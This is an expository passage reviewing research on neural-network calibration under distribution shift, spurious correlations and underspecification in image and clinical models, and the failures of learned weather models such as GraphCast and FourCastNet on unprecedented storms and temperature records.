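Correcting a network's underconfidence on familiar data can worsen its calibration after a shift, if the underconfidence would have offset the shift's effect. Suppose a network with two possible outcomes gives every familiar case 77% confidence and is right 86% of the time. A temperature of 2/3 raises its confidence to 86%, matching its accuracy. Conditions then change, and accuracy drops to 70%. The uncorrected confidence would be 68%, 2 points too low, but the corrected confidence is 76%, 6 points too high.

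At the two highest severities of corruption, every recalibration method raised EVA's expected calibration error. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly moderate shift. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

ResNet and the Vision Transformer still gained from recalibration on both sets, presumably because correcting overconfidence lowers probabilities, and shifted data requires lowering them further. After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower ECEs than the older ones under severe shift, even though recalibration had made some of the good networks worse.

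### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also retrained four of the networks on medical images, starting from their ImageNet weights. The collections contained 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 pictures of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans.

On these four collections, the type of network mattered more than its age. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns with small filters. The Vision Transformer and BEiT cut the picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the other two on all four collections. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections, whereas isotonic regression and smooth fitted curves had done best on familiar ImageNet pictures. Recalibration helped about as much on the skin pictures as it had on web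 photographs, but less on the other three collections.

When Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin pictures, the newer networks also lost their unusual response to shift. ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers infer that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar pictures, not from the networks' design. That can't be the whole explanation, because their Vision Transformer had trained on a similarly broad collection and still behaved like the older networks on ImageNet. Separating the causes would require training many large networks while changing one factor at a time, which the researchers did not attempt.

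They recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images, so it seems a sound choice for that kind of task. The advice to add temperature scaling is weaker if a hospital expects severe shifts, given the ImageNet-A results.

### Corrections under realistic shifts

Artificial blur may not affect a network the way a new scanner does. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 networks on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including new mammography scanners, different stains on tissue slides and photographs from new locations.

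Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whatever correction the researchers applied. A further test indicated that the advantage came from the pretraining rather than the models' size, which supports part of Hekler and colleagues' explanation.

Label smoothing can reduce overconfidence during training by lowering the target for the correct outcome from 100%. Roschewitz and colleagues spread 5% of the probability evenly over all outcomes. With two outcomes, the targets become 97.5% and 2.5%, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the other by log(97.5/2.5), or about 3.7, and increasing the weights indefinitely no longer keeps lowering the loss. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very concentrated probabilities gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight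 tasks. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat the ordinary one.

For single networks, the most effective recalibration under shift added pictures unrelated to the task to the held-out data. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten real cases, and calibration under shift improved even for medical scans. Ordinary temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shift. The pictures probably work by lowering the fitted confidence. On several tasks, this made calibration on familiar data worse, sometimes substantially.

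In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in training. They removed fine detail from some training pictures so that networks would rely less on textures that change between settings, but this made the networks underconfident on familiar data. To correct this, they removed any part of each weight update that would worsen calibration on the original pictures. They report that the full method cut a variant of ECE by 40% on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides.

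Ensembles again did well. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of groups of three networks, which gave better calibration under shift than the individual networks had. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave lower ECEs on shifted data, while applying it after averaging often gave lower ECEs on familiar data. The reason is probably the same as for EVA. Averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence where they disagree, and the resulting underconfidence helps offset the effect of a shift. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence. Adding texture pictures often made the ensembles worse.

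### Fine-tuned language models

Language models can also return a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DO NOT TRAIN AWAY UNCERTAINTY*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. They then tested it on other questions from that set and on three different sets. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE:

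| Questions in the test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 93% | 0.065 | 99% |
| SciQ (science) | 92% | 0.067 | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 80% | 0.183 | 98% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 72% | 0.254 | 97% |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy fell by 21 points, but the model remained almost certain of nearly all its predictions, and its confidence fell by only about 2 points.

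Across several models, Xie and colleagues found that calibration was best early in training or fine-tuning. Further passes added little accuracy but raised the ECE considerably, as one would expect if the weights keep growing on data that the model can fit completely. To reduce this error, they save an early copy of the model and penalise the final model for departing from the copy's probabilities. They also add a second penalty based on the copy's internal features. When they fine-tuned and tested the model on ARC-Challenge, this method cut the ECE from 0.172 to 0.036. When they fine-tuned it on ARC-Easy and tested it on CommonsenseQA, the ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.125, which is still a large error.

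The main comparisons do not include temperature scaling, an obvious alternative that takes little compute. Llama3-8B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the effect of fine-tuning than about the largest models of 2026.

### Shifts that make a network underconfident

Most of these shifts made the task harder. A shift that makes the task easier can have the opposite effect. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) works this out for graph networks, which make predictions about linked items, such as accounts that send each other money, by combining each item's data with its neighbours'. Unlike older image networks, graph networks are often underconfident on familiar data.

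Bahi analysed a simple linear network with two outcomes and many neighbours per item. If the network was calibrated on its training graph, a prediction with a lead of t has a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−t)) but an accuracy on the new graph of 1/(1 + exp(−κt)), where

κ = (2h′ − 1)(1 + 4h(1 − h)ρ) / ((2h − 1)(1 + 4h′(1 − h′)ρ))

Here h is the share of links in the training graph that join items with the same outcome, h′ is that share in the new graph, and ρ measures the signal in each item's own data relative to the noise. The network is overconfident when κ is below 1 and underconfident when it is above 1.

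When h = 0.8 and ρ = 1, lowering h′ to 0.6 makes neighbours less informative and gives κ = 0.28, so predictions with 88% confidence are right only 64% of the time. Raising h′ to 0.9 gives κ = 1.61, and the same predictions are right 96% of the time. In this model, adding noise to the items' own data can cause overconfidence but not underconfidence.

The ideal temperature is 1/κ, but a forecaster can't calculate it from familiar data alone. Bahi added noise to the data in five real graphs and compared several ways of choosing a temperature:

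| Graph | ECE with no correction | Temperature from familiar data | Temperature estimated without new outcomes | Temperature from new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

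The temperature fitted to familiar data helped on four graphs and hurt on one. Bahi's own method estimated accuracy from the network's confidence and how often its predictions changed under small perturbations. It did worse than no correction on all five graphs, although two of the differences were tiny. On amazon-ratings, it estimated 81% accuracy when the true figure was 38%.

Neural networks can therefore no longer be assumed to be overconfident. On familiar data, whether a network is overconfident or underconfident depends on the network and its training, so a forecaster has to measure it. Shifts that make a task harder still tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and a correction fitted on familiar data may then be too weak or adjust confidence in the wrong direction. A single temperature fitted to outcomes from the new setting worked on all of Bahi's graphs. Even a modest number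 of such outcomes could help a forecaster more than a more elaborate correction fitted to old data, though for rare disasters they may take years to arrive.

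## Laboratory tests of spurious cues and of retrained models

Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence, but it does not change the rule the network uses to choose between outcomes. To find out what that rule is, researchers plant a spurious cue in the training data and test the network on cases where the cue is wrong. They also train the same network many times from different random starting points, which can show that several rules fit the data equally well.

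### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a widely used test called Waterbirds. They combined photographs of birds with photographs of places and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, the background matched the bird 95% of the time:

| | Water background | Land background |
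|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups. The small groups barely affect average accuracy. In these proportions, a network that misclassified every waterbird on land and nothing else would still be 98.8% accurate overall.

With standard training, the network was 97.3% accurate on new pictures overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. When exceptions are this rare, a large network can memorise them and still rely on the background to classify new pictures.

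Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. In the first, models had to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious cue. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In the second, models had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the spurious cue. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. In medicine, the equivalent of a waterbird on land might be a gravely ill patient who hasn't had the test that doctors usually order for such patients.

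### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training cases, so a group with 1% of the cases counts for about 1% of the total. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead looks for the weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Suppose one network has a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.05 on everything else, while another has a loss of 0.2 in every group. The average losses are 0.07 and 0.20, so the first network is better by the usual standard. The highest group losses are 2.0 and 0.2, so the second is better by the standard of group DRO. In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups at once but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high.

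At first this did almost nothing for two of the three tasks. A large network can bring the loss close to zero in every group by memorising the training cases, and then there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early, before the networks could fit everything. Worst-group accuracy on new cases was as follows:

| Task | Standard training, full length | Standard training, stopped early | Group DRO, full length | Group DRO, stopped early |
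|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 6.7% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.7% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's gain on Waterbirds is 79 points when both networks are stopped early, but this overstates its benefit because early stopping hurt standard training. With each method at its best, the gains are 26, 47 and 12 points. These are still large, and average accuracy falls by between 1 and 4 points.

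Much stronger weight decay worked about as well as early stopping for group DRO on the two image tasks, but with standard training on Waterbirds it cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that can no longer fit every case misfits the rarest ones first. The result is also consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's proof that a penalty on large weights can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

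### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. On their version of Waterbirds, a network with standard training was 73.8% accurate in its worst group with the backgrounds and 93.7% without them. When every training picture had a background that matched the bird, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained entirely on birds against grey did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

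The fault therefore lay mostly in how the last layer weighted the features, not in the features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a whole picture were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions simply add, lowering the weight on the background should be enough to correct the fault.

Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, takes a network with standard training, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer to a small held-out set. This set has equal numbers of pictures from each combination of bird type and background, so the background carries no information about the bird and using it doesn't lower the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard tests, with far less computation.

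These findings are more encouraging than LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which the network barely learns the true signal. One reason may be that the Waterbirds networks had already learned about animals from ImageNet. Another may be that the theorem assumes a vanishing share of exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of exceptions by joining pictures of cars and trucks to a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the spurious cue. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. When 1% or 5% of the pictures were exceptions, a new last layer identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

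### Looking for features that hold everywhere

Group DRO and last-layer retraining require someone to name the cue and label the cases that have it. Invariant risk minimisation instead requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals or regions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe its aim as getting the network to use only features that are stable across environments.

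Suppose a cue is right 95% of the time in one region and 75% of the time in another. A network that turns the cue into a 95% forecast is calibrated in the first region and overconfident in the second, and no other single probability suits both. A cue that is right 80% of the time in both regions causes no such conflict. A common version of the method multiplies the logits by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds this penalty to the loss:

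λ × the sum over environments e of (dLₑ/dw at w = 1)²

Here Lₑ is the loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when no rescaling of the logits would lower the loss in that environment, so the penalty disappears when temperature scaling would not lower the loss in any training environment. The penalty can't remove a cue that works equally well in every training environment and then fails in a new one.

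Delzer and Bender did not test this method, but they cite several independent comparisons of remedies for spurious cues. These often gave mixed results, and in some of them standard training did at least as well as the remedies.

### Why the gains may not carry over

Part of the reason is tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the leading methods, including ones that need no group labels during training, are all tuned on validation data with many cases from the small groups. They also cite a 2021 study in which careful tuning made simple resampling and reweighting competitive. Published baselines also differ. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% accuracy in the worst group and Kirichenko and colleagues reported 73.8%, though both used the same network design and a 95% match between bird and background. This 13.8-point difference, which comes from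 details of the pictures and the training, is more than half of group DRO's 26-point gain.

Delzer and Bender tested the remedies with very little data. In four of their five image tasks, the cue matched the outcome in 98% of cases, and the 800 training pictures included only eight exceptions of each kind. The fifth task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, had a natural cue in the follicle's size. With correct group labels, worst-group accuracy was:

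| Task (spurious cue) | No remedy | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

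The set-up probably weakened the two older methods, as Delzer and Bender acknowledge. They applied group DRO to networks that had already finished training, not from the start. For the four tasks with planted cues, they retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training pictures. The networks already classified most of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero and there was almost nothing to learn from. The follicle task had 372 pictures for retraining the last layer, and the method worked much better there.

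The counterfactual method alters a picture just enough to change the network's prediction, then asks an expert whether the true answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. This method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. But Bender is one of its inventors, and the "expert" in these tests was another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. None of the other methods had that help, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a reliable expert than for the ranking of the algorithms.

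Choosing between versions of a network was also unreliable. For the planted cues, the 200 validation pictures included only two exceptions of each kind. A version that is right on half of all such exceptions has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so about five out of 20 such versions would look perfect on that group. Forecasters of rare disasters are likely to face the same problem, since they may have only a handful of past events in which the usual cue was wrong.

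Group labels are often unavailable too. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by mapping which parts of each picture influenced the network and then grouping pictures with similar heat maps. This worked reliably only for the brightness task, where the cue was simplest. For hair colour it produced no usable labels. For smiling, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there.

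### Penalties that remove the wrong feature

Some methods are meant to discourage shortcuts by penalising weights on features that experts don't know to cause the outcome. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested such methods on simulated data with two known causes, two unknown causes and one shortcut.

All the penalties worked in a linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, because the model could get the same information from those causes without a penalty. When the shortcut was correlated with the unknown causes, or was a noisy copy of the outcome, every method failed except one that scales each penalty by an estimate of the feature's causal effect. Hong and colleagues had supplied that method with an effect of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which largely identified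 the shortcut in advance.

Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent unknown causes, each with variance 1, and the shortcut equals that sum in the training data. Using the causes takes two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2. Using the shortcut, rescaled to variance 1, takes one weight of 1.41, for a smaller penalty of 1.41.

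Hong and colleagues also claim to prove that a ridge penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. That can't be right in general, because ridge raised the spurious feature's weight from 0 to 0.23 in the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9. In their own simulation, ridge also increased the model's dependence on a shortcut that was correlated with unknown causes. Their proof shows that ridge shrinks the weights along certain combinations of features, which doesn't imply that it shrinks the weight on each feature.

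Their practical warnings are better supported. Penalties that worked in the linear model failed in a small neural network, even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. In a sentence-pair task, penalties strong enough to remove the shortcut also made predictions worse. The methods also worked poorly for predicting the length of intensive-care stays when the researchers added to the data ten artificial shortcuts that closely tracked the outcome.

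### Same data, different seed

In the two-cue example, every well-trained copy of the model would rely on the spurious cue. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D’Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a different problem, underspecification, in which copies that use different rules can score equally well.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. It predicts the outcome as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data x₁ and x₂ both always equal the outcome. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. Starting weights of 0.4 and −0.4 become 0.9 and 0.1, while −0.4 and 0.4 become 0.1 and 0.9. Both trained models predict held-out data from the same source perfectly, but for a new case with x₁ = 1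 and x₂ = −1, the first predicts 0.8 and the second −0.8.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized networks. They kept the data, design and training procedure fixed and changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training cases. They checked that the copies scored alike on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test can compare accuracy between subgroups, as worst-group accuracy does, or measure accuracy on data shifted in a specific way, such as blurred photographs.

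Copies with nearly equal held-out scores behaved differently on stress tests in every area that D'Amour and colleagues studied, including ordinary photographs, medical images and clinical risk prediction from health records. The held-out score therefore had not determined how a network would behave. A harder test or a cue shared by every copy could explain an equal loss of accuracy in all the copies, but not the differences between them.

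Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured what this can mean for individual patients. They trained each of several models 100 times, changing only the seed, and compared the risks that the 100 versions gave to the same simulated patients. They also calculated how often two versions disagreed about whether a patient's risk was above a decision threshold of about 53%. If 90 of the 100 versions put a patient above the threshold, for example, about 18% of pairs disagree. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the results were:

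| Model | Spread of risks, 500 training patients | Pairs that disagree | Spread of risks, 5,000 training patients | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fitted exactly | 0 points | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Logistic regression, fitted by stochastic gradient descent | 8.3 points | 5.9% | 10.5 points | 10.1% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 10.7 points | 7.6% | 6.9 points | 5.0% |
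| Network with two hidden layers | 13.7 points | 6.2% | 9.3 points | 6.9% |

The spread is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. Overall accuracy hardly changed between versions. For the larger network with 500 training patients, it averaged 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

Miller and Blume conclude that neural networks are much less stable than logistic regression. Their figures support this for logistic regression fitted exactly, but not for the version fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which varied more than either network with 5,000 training patients. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has only one best solution, so this variation must come from stopping training before reaching it. Some of the networks' variation may have the same cause, in which case different seeds don't always produce different rules.

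Miller and Blume also say that changing the seed has an effect comparable to drawing a new set of training patients. For the larger network, this is a fair description with 5,000 patients, where the spread was 15.4 points for a new set of patients and 9.3 for the seed alone. With 500 patients, it overstates the seed's effect, because the spreads were 49.1 and 13.7 points.

A repeat of the experiment used real data from a heart-attack trial in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but mostly for patients at high risk. The relevant treatment threshold was about 7%, so much of this variation would not have changed a decision.

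As with the network that sorted stars from moons, a good held-out score doesn't show which rule a model learned. A deep ensemble, which averages several copies of a model, would reduce the variation in a patient's predicted risk, but its predictions could still depend on the wrong features.

### Cues that nobody planted

Planted cues give precise results because researchers know exactly which cases break the correlation. But worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that researchers thought to define, so a network could score well in all four Waterbirds groups and still rely on lighting or traces of image editing.

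While looking for the cues they had chosen to study, Delzer and Bender found two others. Some tissue slides from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in their sample the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. In the hair-colour task, their method often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. They had no labels for either cue, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy depended on it. A black bar is easy to see, but a misleading pattern in blood tests or pressure maps might go unnoticed.

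Training several copies of a model can help, because disagreement between them can reveal an arbitrary choice of rule before anyone has identified the cue. But someone still has to find cases where the copies' rules give different predictions. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the copies may rely on the same cue. Because the experimenters chose how strong to make the planted cues, a forecaster can't use their results to estimate how many such cues a real data set contains.

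## Weather tests beyond the training record: single-value forecasts

Weather forecasting allows a more direct check of how often working systems fail than tests with planted cues or blurred photographs, which show only how networks can fail. Several neural networks now match or beat the best physics-based models on average, and researchers can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. They can also test a network on past weather more extreme than anything in its training data.

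### How a learned weather model makes a forecast

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather at every point of a global grid, using a physics-based model corrected with observations from the time. ERA5's grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator.

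FourCastNet, one of the first of these models, describes the atmosphere at one moment by 20 variables at each of about a million grid points. It learns a function M, with weights θ, that turns the state x at one time into the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Training compares each prediction with the ERA5 values for that time and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, usually the mean squared error. For longer forecasts, the model uses its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps.

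A physics-based model also moves forward in steps, but it calculates each one from equations for motion, heat and moisture, which still hold at temperatures that nobody has recorded. It can still be wrong at those temperatures because it has to approximate clouds and other processes smaller than its grid. A learned model runs at least 10,000 times faster but has only the patterns in its training data. It also depends on physics-based models, which produce that data and usually its starting conditions, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

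Most weather in an ordinary test year resembles that of earlier years, so a good average score is weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, or predict beyond the range of its training data. Record-breaking weather is a direct test of this ability.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an unprecedented event. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the data. They trained FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015, using five random seeds for each. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), which falls as the storm strengthens.

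| Version | What the researchers left out |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | All moments with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all Category 3–5 storms and 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no Category 3–5 storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Moments with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
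| No strong Atlantic storms | Moments with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

They then tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which had pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5. Some forecasts began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa and others a day after.

The full and random-removal versions forecast the storms fairly well, though their predicted storms were consistently a little too weak. The version trained without strong storms did not forecast them well. When it started from a weak storm, it forecast the first day of strengthening with some skill, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm already past 988 hPa, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

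In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the full and random-removal versions reached Category 5 pressures, but about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for all five days. These forecasts showed a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. All five seeds had the same fault, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected it.

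Standard scores didn't reveal the fault, because the version without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1–2 storms and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Its average accuracy was good despite its failure on a small but important group, as with the waterbirds on land.

This version's training data included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but the network apparently couldn't apply what it had learned from them to tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

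Forecasts were much better when strong storms from another ocean remained in the training data. The version trained without strong Pacific storms and the version trained without strong Atlantic storms each forecast strengthening for every test storm in the region whose strong storms had been removed, often to well below 970 hPa. The version without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on three of the 13 Pacific storms. It may have done worse on the others partly because it had fewer training examples, since the western Pacific accounted for about half of the data removed from the version with no strong storms.

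This is strong causal evidence, because the random-removal version rules out the smaller training set as the explanation. But Sun and colleagues tested only one older model on one kind of extreme. The gap from Category 2 to Category 5 is also wide, so a network might still correctly forecast a storm slightly stronger than any it trained on. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the limit because those models learn in a similar way. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

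The researchers also checked whether the forecasts satisfied gradient-wind balance, a physical relation between wind and pressure in a cyclone. The version trained on the full data violated it about as much as the version trained without strong storms, even though it forecast storm strength much better. Forcing a network to satisfy this relation might therefore do little to improve its forecasts of unseen storms.

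*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful removal experiment. StormGen, a network that generates possible rainstorms, was trained without 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. It still generated storms in the excluded range, but the researchers had set it to produce an extreme storm each time. A network that can generate such storms under that setting may not be able to forecast when one is coming.

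### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killing five people and causing about $3 billion in insured losses. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm.

Some learned models nevertheless forecast the storm well. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS predicted a peak above 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, got the timing right but predicted a peak of only about 25 mm.

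A network could forecast twice the local record in two ways. It could extrapolate from weaker rain near Dubai, or it could use what the researchers call translocation, carrying over a pattern from storms of the same kind that brought at least as much rain to other regions. ERA5 contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, so the rainfall was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the training data as a whole.

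To tell the two apart, the researchers capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours for similar storms outside Dubai, left the Dubai data unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on this modified data. They reasoned that the cap should make no difference if GraphCast was extrapolating from local rain, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

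The experiment shows that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain elsewhere to Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The altered data still included storms of this kind, but with no more than 30 mm of rain. A network that could otherwise extrapolate might have learned that limit and applied it to Dubai too. Retraining from scratch without the heavy storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a better test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

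GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain within its training range. The five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020–2023 peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

Part of the reason is smoothing. Suppose a narrow band of rain will drop 90 mm on one of three towns, each equally likely, and miss the other two. A forecast of 30 mm for every town can't be right, but its total squared error is always 60² + 30² + 30² = 5,400. A forecast of 90 mm for one town and none for the others is exactly right a third of the time. Otherwise it is off by 90 mm in two towns, for a total of 16,200. Its expected error is 10,800, twice that of the even forecast. Training on squared error therefore rewards forecasting moderate rain everywhere.

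Smoothing seems to explain much of FuXi's error in Dubai. FuXi's training rewards accuracy over longer periods, up to 13 days in one part of the system, and small weather features are hard to place that far ahead. The local record can't have been a strict limit on its forecasts, because its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, well above that record.

### Heat, cold and wind records

Dubai was a single event, but in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on hundreds of thousands of local records. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. They also tested operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the analysis ECMWF produces for its own forecasts, rather than from ERA5.

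For each grid point on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value at midnight or noon UTC in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. A mild January temperature could therefore be a heat record if it was higher than every January reading at that point from 1979 to 2017. The researchers didn't update these thresholds after each new record, because the models weren't retrained.

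| Records in 2020 | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ERA5 | 162,751 | 32,991 | 53,345 |
| In ECMWF's operational analysis | 170,136 | 109,155 | 338,235 |

The ERA5 heat records make up about one in 1,100 of the readings the researchers checked. One heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points and on several days, so the records provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent records would. However, HRES also did better when the researchers kept only the largest excess at each point in each month.

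Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three learned models had lower wind errors at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and smaller, but generally still present, beyond five days. The same pattern held in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

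The learned models also forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, making both kinds of extreme look milder than they were. In two-day forecasts, the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The models behaved as if the old record were a soft limit on their forecasts. With a hard limit of 38°C, for example, a model would be 1 degree too low on a 39°C day and 4 degrees too low on a 42°C day. HRES underestimated heat and wind extremes only slightly, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

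The learned models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast roughly the right number. For any given share of records caught, HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast. The learned models tended to err on the same events, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that a forecast was right.

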